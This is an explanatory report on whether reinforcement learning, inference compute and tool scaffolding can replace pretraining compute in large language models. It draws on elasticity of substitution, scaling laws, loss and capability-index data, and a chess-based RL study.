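# Can post-training, inference compute and tools replace pretraining compute?

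## What does it mean for one AI input to replace another?

The capability of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, comes from several inputs. The oldest and traditionally the largest is pretraining compute, the computation used to train a model to predict the next piece of a huge body of text. Other inputs are post-training (all the training after that stage), inference compute (the computation a finished model uses each time it runs) and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and a way to use them). Economists measure how far one input can replace another by writing output as a function of the inputs and calculating a number called the elasticity of substitution. For AI, that number bears on whether a developer short of pretraining compute can make up the difference with other inputs, and therefore on whether laws that single out models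 by their training compute cover the capable ones.

### From raw text to a working agent

A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Its developer has collected ten trillion tokens of text and code, a token being a short word or a fragment of a longer one. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of repetitions, the developer has a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given an exam question, it may well continue with four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another.

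Post-training makes the pretrained model usable. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program. A checker runs the program's tests, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Heavy use of RL produced the "reasoning models" that appeared from late 2024, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer.

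After training, the parameters can stay fixed. The same model can answer in 200 tokens, reason for 100,000, or make a hundred separate attempts from which some procedure picks the best. The compute used to run the model in each case is inference compute. But the model only produces text. Scaffolding (also called a harness) carries out the commands in that text, such as opening the file or running the tests, then feeds the result back and lets the model continue. With this loop, and perhaps a memory and a search engine, the model becomes an agent that can fix the program by itself.

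In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. These roles can overlap. A search tool can fetch a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining, and a long enough chain of reasoning can re-derive a formula the model doesn't reliably recall. Without such overlap, there would be little room for one input to replace another, since no harness can apply knowledge that isn't there. How much the inputs overlap is an empirical question.

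### Counting the compute

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Running a model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about three times as much per token, since the algorithm must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter. With N parameters and D training tokens, then:

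training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

compute to run the model ≈ 2 × N per token

The imaginary model took 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. It takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token. A hundred attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, come to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, about one three-millionth of the pretraining bill. (The rules are approximate. They leave out a cost that grows with the length of the text, and for models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, N means the active ones.)

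RL compute has to be counted with both formulas, the inference formula for generating the model's attempts and the training formula for training on them. The total also depends on which work is included. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the standard method adds up pretraining and post-training compute but often leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic training data or to distil a large model into a smaller one by training on its outputs. This can make pretraining compute seem to have been replaced when it has only been left out of the count. If a small model does well because a large one generated its training data, the result still depended on the large model's pretraining.

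Scaffolding has no natural unit, so researchers usually convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

What pretraining compute buys follows a fairly regular pattern, called a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. E is the part of the error that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from having too little data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling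 the parameters cuts the parameter term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18%. With 70 billion parameters, even unlimited data would only lower the loss to about 1.77.

So even within pretraining, parameters and data can substitute for each other. The scaling law doesn't include post-training, inference compute or scaffolding, so analyzing those requires a more general tool.

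### Isoquants and the elasticity of substitution

A production function gives the output from each combination of inputs. We can write it as Y = f(T, I), where Y is output, T is pretraining compute and I is another input, such as inference compute per task. The combinations of T and I that give the same output form a curve called an isoquant. Moving along it means reducing T and adding just enough I to keep output the same.

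The slope of the isoquant is the marginal rate of substitution (MRS): how much extra I makes up for the loss of one small unit of T. It equals the marginal return to T divided by the marginal return to I. Usually it rises as T gets scarcer, because the easy replacements come first. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how fast it rises:

σ = (change in ln(I/T)) / (change in ln(MRS)), along one isoquant

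Suppose a developer moves along the isoquant until the ratio of I to T has doubled, and replacing another unit of T now takes four times as much I. Then σ = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. If the MRS had risen by a factor of only 1.41, σ would have been 2. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

The usual formula for working with this idea keeps σ the same everywhere, hence its name, the constant-elasticity form:

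Y = [aT^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much T counts, and ρ governs the curvature. In this formula the MRS equals a/(1 − a) × (I/T)^(1 − ρ), so doubling I/T multiplies the MRS by 2^(1 − ρ). Dividing the logarithm of 2 by the logarithm of 2^(1 − ρ) gives σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The table below shows how much I is needed to keep output at 1 as T falls, starting from one unit of each input with a = ½.

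| σ | ρ | Isoquant | I needed at T = 0.75 | at T = 0.5 | at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | T + I = 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | √T + √I = 2 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 2.84 |
| 1 | → 0 | T × I = 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1/T + 1/I = 2 | 1.5 | impossible | impossible |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | → −∞ | smaller of T and I = 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

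Perfect substitutes replace each other at a constant rate. When inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as with lorries and drivers, extra units of one are useless without more of the other. At σ = 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, more I can make up for any cut in T, but each further unit cut takes more I than the last. When σ is below 1, some minimum amount of T is irreplaceable. In the row for σ = 0.5, no amount of I can replace the last half unit of T. Parameters and data in the Chinchilla law have a σ of roughly three quarters, so they are subject to the same kind of limit.

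When a developer gives up only a quarter of the pretraining compute (the T = 0.75 column), the rows from perfect substitutes down to σ = 0.5 differ by a few tenths of a unit. Noisy measurements could easily hide differences that small, so experiments with small cuts may not show which row is right. The differences grow at large cuts, but experiments that hold output fixed while cutting pretraining tenfold are much harder to find.

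Epoch AI has used this kind of production function to study the tradeoff between training and inference compute. It assumes that, for a given model, doubling inference compute (I) doubles output, since one can run twice as many copies. It also assumes that dividing training compute (T) by any factor x can be offset by multiplying inference compute by x^c, for some constant c. Together, these assumptions make output proportional to I × T^c. The MRS of that function is c × I/T, which doubles whenever I/T doubles, so σ is exactly 1. This value follows from assuming that c is constant and was not measured. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty, and adds that in practice the tradeoff holds over only a few orders of magnitude before more of one kind of compute stops making up for the other. Past that range, σ must be lower. Output here also means the amount of work done at a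 given quality. Twice as many copies will fix twice as many ordinary bugs, but they may not help with a bug that no copy can fix.

### Rates, curvature and cross-effects

Discussions of whether RL or inference "replaces" pretraining tend to run together three different questions.

One question is how much inference compute gives the same improvement as ten times more pretraining. Epoch AI's c and compute-equivalent gains both answer this with a rate of exchange, which applies at a particular mix of inputs. Every row of the table with a smooth isoquant has the same one-for-one rate at the starting point, but the rows diverge widely further along. Finding that a technique gives the same improvement as a fivefold increase in training compute therefore does not determine σ.

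The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how the rate changes as substitution proceeds. This matters more than today's rate in determining whether a developer can keep cutting pretraining, because spending more can overcome a bad rate that holds steady but not a good rate that collapses.

The cross-effect is whether more of one input raises the marginal return to the other. A positive cross-effect doesn't show that the inputs are complements, with σ below 1, because every finite σ produces one in the constant-elasticity form. In the row with σ = 2, where the inputs are substitutes, quadrupling T from a starting point of one unit of each input raises the marginal return to I by half. So if RL yields larger gains on a stronger base model, the σ between RL and pretraining could still be 0.5 or 5.

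Another weakness of the cross-effect is that it depends on the scale used to measure output. If output is √(T × I), more T raises the return to I. But if we measure the same output by its logarithm, ½ ln T + ½ ln I, neither input affects the return to the other, even though the technology hasn't changed.

σ survives this treatment. Rescaling the output, by logarithms or in any other way that preserves the order of the results, puts new labels on the isoquants and leaves the curves where they were. Both marginal returns get multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in the MRS. That is a real convenience in AI, where nobody knows the proper scale for capability.

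The choice of scale matters more for inputs. Changing the unit, for example to trillions of FLOP, doesn't affect σ, but a non-linear scale bends the isoquants and changes σ. If σ is 0.5 with both inputs in FLOP, an analyst who recorded the square root of each input would get one third from the same data. Logarithms have a larger effect, turning the isoquant T × I = 1 into ln T + ln I = 0, a straight line that looks like perfect substitution. AI researchers nearly always plot compute on logarithmic axes, where a straight trade-off line means that σ = 1 and that each further unit of one input takes more of the other to replace. Measuring pretraining by the loss it achieves also changes σ, since loss is a very non-linear function of compute.

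### Measuring the output

An isoquant joins combinations with equal output, so someone has to decide when two outputs are equal. AI researchers use three kinds of measure.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the simplest measure. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a text kept out of training, then averaging these values over all tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a value of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed pretraining loss as a common yardstick for progress across developers and published OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these figures come from a fixed set of held-out material from OpenAI's codebase.

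Loss measures pretraining very well, but it is the wrong output for a study of substitution because it does not reflect the effects of the other inputs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not depend on RL. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who welcomed the figures, makes the same complaint in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and adds that scores also vary with the training data and the way text is cut into tokens, which makes comparisons between developers shaky.

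OpenAI's models show how far loss and capability can diverge. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article in which GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below both reasoning models. Judged by loss alone, RL and long reasoning added almost nothing to o3. Kaplan interprets loss as tending to set a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum.

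Benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right, reflect all four inputs, but only over a limited range of capability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, in figures from the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the highest score a model can legitimately earn is about 93%. According to the essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, a test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to capabilities near that level, while one with questions of widely varying difficulty covers a broader range but measures each part of it less precisely. Near the ceiling, a model with a tenth of the pretraining can match a much stronger one simply because neither can score much higher, which makes it look as if another input has replaced pretraining.

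Capability indices try to get round the ceiling by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = S(k × (C − D))

S is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the slope k describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. When a model's capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, the model scores 50%. The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

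The data do not determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding the same number to every C and D, or multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by it, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026, therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. On that scale, Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 in September 2026. The organisation treats the scale as linear, so that in theory a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere along it. That is a strong claim, because the spacing depends on the choice of the logistic curve, and another S-shaped curve would space the models somewhat differently. The spacing matters for judging whether progress is speeding up, but finding σ requires only knowing which models are equally capable.

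Even that is known only roughly. The ECI puts GPT-4.5, a very large model without long reasoning, at 137.6, and o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released five months earlier, at 136.6. The two appear to lie on the same isoquant with very different inputs, but their 90% intervals, 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5 and 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini, leave room for a difference of a few points. Scaffolding adds to the uncertainty, because Ho and colleagues took many scores from outside sources that generally do not put different models in the same scaffold. Some of a model's measured capability may therefore come from the software around it.

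The deeper difficulty is that one number can't fully capture capability, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Their prediction errors support this. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the scale into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and an axis for older question-answering tests. Models have passed every human comparison group on scientific knowledge, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence.

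Two models with the same average score can therefore differ on nearly every task, and each task has its own isoquants. In competition mathematics, a computer can often check the answer, so only one of a hundred attempts has to succeed, and extra inference compute helps a lot. If a model never learned an obscure fact, a hundred attempts to recall it help little, but a search engine helps a lot. An estimate of σ for competition mathematics would therefore be almost useless for predicting σ for factual recall.

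## Is pretraining slowing down?

The claim that pretraining is slowing down can mean four things: developers have stopped putting more compute into each run, each tenfold increase in compute improves models less than it used to, text is running out, or base models have stopped getting better. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another, but one can be true when another is false. A developer can improve its base models without extra compute, for example by choosing better text, and can also use ten times the compute and gain little. The best evidence on whether other inputs can replace pretraining compute would come from a period in which pretraining stood still while capability rose, because other inputs would then have to account for the rise.

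### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In the autumn of 2024, news outlets ran headlines declaring scaling dead, after reports that AI companies no longer gained enough from bigger pretraining runs to justify them. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

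GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number GPT release, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it very likely used less than GPT-4.5. That estimate covers both pretraining and post-training in the final training run, but not experiments. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

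Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs anywhere grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the same period, but they weren't producing the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its competitors. Compute per run kept growing across the industry, but it nearly stopped growing for the most capable models.

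### Why OpenAI used less compute

Epoch AI's explanation is that, with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute and cost far less. Until late 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques reduce the pretraining needed roughly tenfold, so $20 million of pretraining with the new post-training would match $200 million with the old. This rough estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

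Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new post-training techniques to GPT-4.5. Post-training at a new scale takes many experiments and a lot of specially designed data, and a larger model is slower and more expensive to run through its practice tasks. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic was ahead in coding and the public had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. It therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

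OpenAI was also short of chips. You estimates that the company had around 500,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. A rough calculation puts the number at about 320,000 for a 90-day run. An H100, the standard chip of the time, sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP over 90 days. Transformer cites an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute, which would have left about 280,000 chips for all training and experiments.

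Neither constraint was permanent. One estimate was that compute for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and tripling it after that would require a large increase in total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected the growth in post-training to slow within about a year and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

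In its later announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model partly to "big bets" on pretraining. This fits the forecast, but a phrase in a product launch is weak evidence about FLOP. You didn't expect a new 10^27 FLOP pretraining run before 2027, and thought that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute every two years was no longer realistic, because computing capacity would have to grow tenfold each year.

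### What a tenfold increase buys

The Chinchilla scaling law has implied diminishing returns from the beginning. Take the part of the loss that training can remove, which is everything above the floor E. If a developer increases parameters and data together in the best proportion, the removable loss shrinks as a power of compute C:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.15)

Ten times more compute removes about 30% of the remaining removable loss. Starting from 0.25, which is roughly Chinchilla's figure, three successive tenfold increases reduce the loss by 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. Each increase helps less than the one before, but that was already true in 2020. A real slowdown would mean that returns had dropped below what the scaling law predicts.

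GPT-4.5's poor reception is weak evidence that pretraining is slowing down. On the ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4, released two years earlier. A straight line from GPT-4 through Anthropic's best non-reasoning model of October 2024 would have reached about 136 by February 2025, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, so it was an ordinary step for a model without long reasoning. It looked bad because reasoning models had already passed it. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 in December, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8.

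However, this doesn't prove that returns held up, because better methods also contributed to those 11 points, and the index can't separate their share from compute's.

Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, yet it wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Either diminishing returns or a worse training recipe could explain that. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology leans towards the second explanation, saying xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result".

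### Is text running out?

Under the Chinchilla law, making the best use of ten times as much compute takes about 3.5 times as much text. A hundredfold increase in compute, the old step from one GPT to the next, takes about 12 times as much. The public web doesn't grow that fast. Without more text, adding compute soon brings little improvement. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even a model with unlimited parameters would only reduce the loss from 1.94 to about 1.85.

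Developers can get round this by selecting better text from what exists or by generating synthetic text with other models. Patel and Han (2026) point out in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that a developer who filters very strictly has to train on the surviving text dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger collection of worse text. They add that developers train frontier models on far more text than is optimal for their size, up to 100 times as much, because a small model is cheaper to run during RL and for customers. Heavier use of RL and inference therefore increases the demand for text.

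It isn't publicly known whether synthetic text can fill the gap, and Patel and Han didn't test it. They warn that if synthetic text can't, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, but say they have no active reason to expect this. The best evidence against a hard limit is that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, though this evidence is indirect.

### Thirteen OpenAI models

Through 2024 and 2025, outsiders couldn't check whether base models had stopped improving, because the leading companies kept their models' losses private. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. He concedes that the figures help competitors see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

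Two days later, Cotra and Denain, together with Tom Cunningham, published an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss declined by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

Sceptics' claim that base models had stopped improving was nearly right about OpenAI for about three years. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 brought a very large improvement, so the claim was already out of date when the data appeared.

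The evidence for the break comes from few models, and METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. OpenAI admits that the held-out text is a small sample. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

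A change in how models cut text into tokens could make progress look slower than it was. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, for a total of 90. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 90 tokens and the total loss stays the same, the average rises to 1.0, so the model looks worse even though it predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the flat stretch after GPT-4 may hide some real progress. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026.

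In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) criticises METR for leaving out a mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI then had two years' worth of improvements to apply and a stock of compute that it hadn't been able to use well. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for another scale-up. gw considers this the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

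METR updated its analysis after Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI was catching up. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because the two companies used different test data.

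The faster pace would be temporary if it reflects a catch-up, but it could last or increase if AI systems are speeding up the research itself. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Less than a year of data since the break is too little to tell a temporary speed-up from a new trend.

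The most useful missing number is each model's training compute. Raschka, who takes the series as proof that pretraining isn't plateauing, would like to see the same plot with FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay further along the same curve as the earlier ones, compute would explain the break. If they fell below that curve, OpenAI would have found ways to get more from each FLOP.

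Without those figures, guesses about compute vary widely. Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.78, which is about nine months at the new pace, and the Chinchilla exponent applies. If all of the initial loss is removable, this would take 2.5 times as much compute. If half is removable, it would take about 7.5 times as much, and if the removable part is only 0.25, about 70 times as much.

### Better base models from the same compute

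Patel and Han set out to measure how much pretraining improves when compute stays fixed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, such as an old recipe with new text, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses measured on different training texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They also repeated runs to average out some of the noise.

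At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text gave the same improvement as 12.0 times more compute, and six years of better recipes gave the same improvement as 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding a text effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. In 2019, the standard open text collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers could start from the whole web and train a classifier to pick the pages that would most improve a model.

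By the Chinchilla formula, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so base models can keep improving without larger training runs if efficiency keeps rising. The mix of training text also affects the loss. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and Raschka lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices behind recent gains. Adding more code should lower the loss on code, even if the model gets no better at predicting other text.

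The 12.0 and 3.7 figures can't be assumed to hold at the frontier, because a run of 10^19 FLOP is ten million times smaller than one of 10^26. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal, whereas a large model may do better with a bigger and messier collection. The experiment probably also understates the value of the recipes. Patel and Han argue that the recipes' main contribution was to make very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the available memory, and a small run gains nothing from that.

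Studies of substitution therefore can't treat a FLOP of pretraining in 2025 as the same input as one in 2019. If a recent model matches an older one that had ten times its pretraining compute, better text may explain much of the improvement that would otherwise be attributed to RL or inference.

### The capability index speeds up

AI capabilities improved faster than before even while OpenAI's base models barely changed. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that progress sped up by 90% starting in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models.

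Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted the following six months. The measures were the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing); and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

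WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and RL works best. Progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

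The timing also differs between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the index by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no acceleration that year, but they show a similar one, also about twofold, in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations come from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the index rises faster when a company scales up RL. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that speed up its research.

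The index did not accelerate again when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the index rose by about 14 points a year. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers have suggested a reason, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. Models differ in how well they use a long output, and gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between that skill and raw prediction, so the index and the loss needn't change pace at the same time. Alternatively, growth in post-training may have slowed, as Epoch AI had predicted, just as pretraining picked up, which would have kept the total on trend.

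Either way, capability improved separately from base-model quality for long enough to provide useful evidence. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-5.5 came out 14 months later and scores 159 on the ECI, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. At the rate non-reasoning models improved, a 21-point gain would take three and a half years.

The part of the slowdown claim that holds up is that in 2024 and 2025, developers of the most capable models increased post-training and inference compute much faster than pretraining compute. OpenAI comes closest to an ideal test, because its base model barely improved while the other inputs multiplied. Even there, RL, longer reasoning and higher inference spending all arrived within a few months of each other, so the index measures their combined effect. Estimating RL's share requires studies that vary RL alone.

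## How much pretraining can reinforcement learning replace?

To measure RL's contribution cleanly, researchers would take base models that differ only in how much pretraining they received, give each one several different amounts of RL, and compare the results. This would cost far too much with commercial language models, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. In their experiments, RL could make up for missing pretraining, but the amount of RL required grew very quickly as the gap widened. RL also worked faster on models that had received a lot of pretraining.

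### Training chess models from scratch

Shen and colleagues used models with an ordinary language model architecture and between 5 million and 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on human games from the website Lichess, with each move written as four tokens, so predicting the next token meant predicting what a human player would do. They then fine-tuned the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, where a model received a reward of 1 for playing every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

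Chess suits this purpose because small models can already play it reasonably well and a computer can check every move. The researchers also controlled everything the models had seen, which nobody can do with a model trained on the web. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. The results fit a fairly simple formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

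R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that a model solves at the first attempt, and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. L is the pretraining loss, here the error in predicting human moves in games the model hasn't seen. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, 10^20 FLOP, so f(L) is the value of R that a model with loss L reaches after that much RL. The term in brackets is the number of tenfold steps by which C_RL is above or below C_ref. The slope g(N, T) is the gain in R from each tenfold step, and it depends on the number of parameters, N, and pretraining tokens, T.

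The relationship behind f(L) is very strong, and it grew stronger as the models received more RL. The rank correlation between their pretraining loss and their scores had a magnitude of 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. A magnitude of 1 would mean that sorting the models by loss also sorted them perfectly by score.

The slope was greater for models with more pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL improved them more. The slope rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and the number of parameters had a weaker effect.

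Suppose, for example, that after 10^20 FLOP of RL, a well-pretrained model solves 50% of the puzzles and a less-pretrained one solves 40%, and that the weaker model gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL. It would need 100 times as much RL, or 10^22 FLOP, to reach 50%. A model that was 20 points behind and gained at the same rate would need 10,000 times as much. In practice, models with less pretraining also gain less from each tenfold increase, so the amount of RL required grows even faster.

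The straight line also overstates the gains from RL, which follow an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens over a long enough run. Shen and colleagues fitted a line because most of their runs stopped well before the plateau, and their reference point of 10^20 FLOP is already at the top of the range they tested.

### Splitting a training budget

The same experiments show how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. For each model size and total budget, Shen and colleagues took every available pretraining checkpoint, spent the remaining compute on RL, and noted which split gave the best score. With small budgets, the best split put nearly everything into pretraining, because starting RL earlier didn't make up for having a weaker pretrained model. The best share for RL rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

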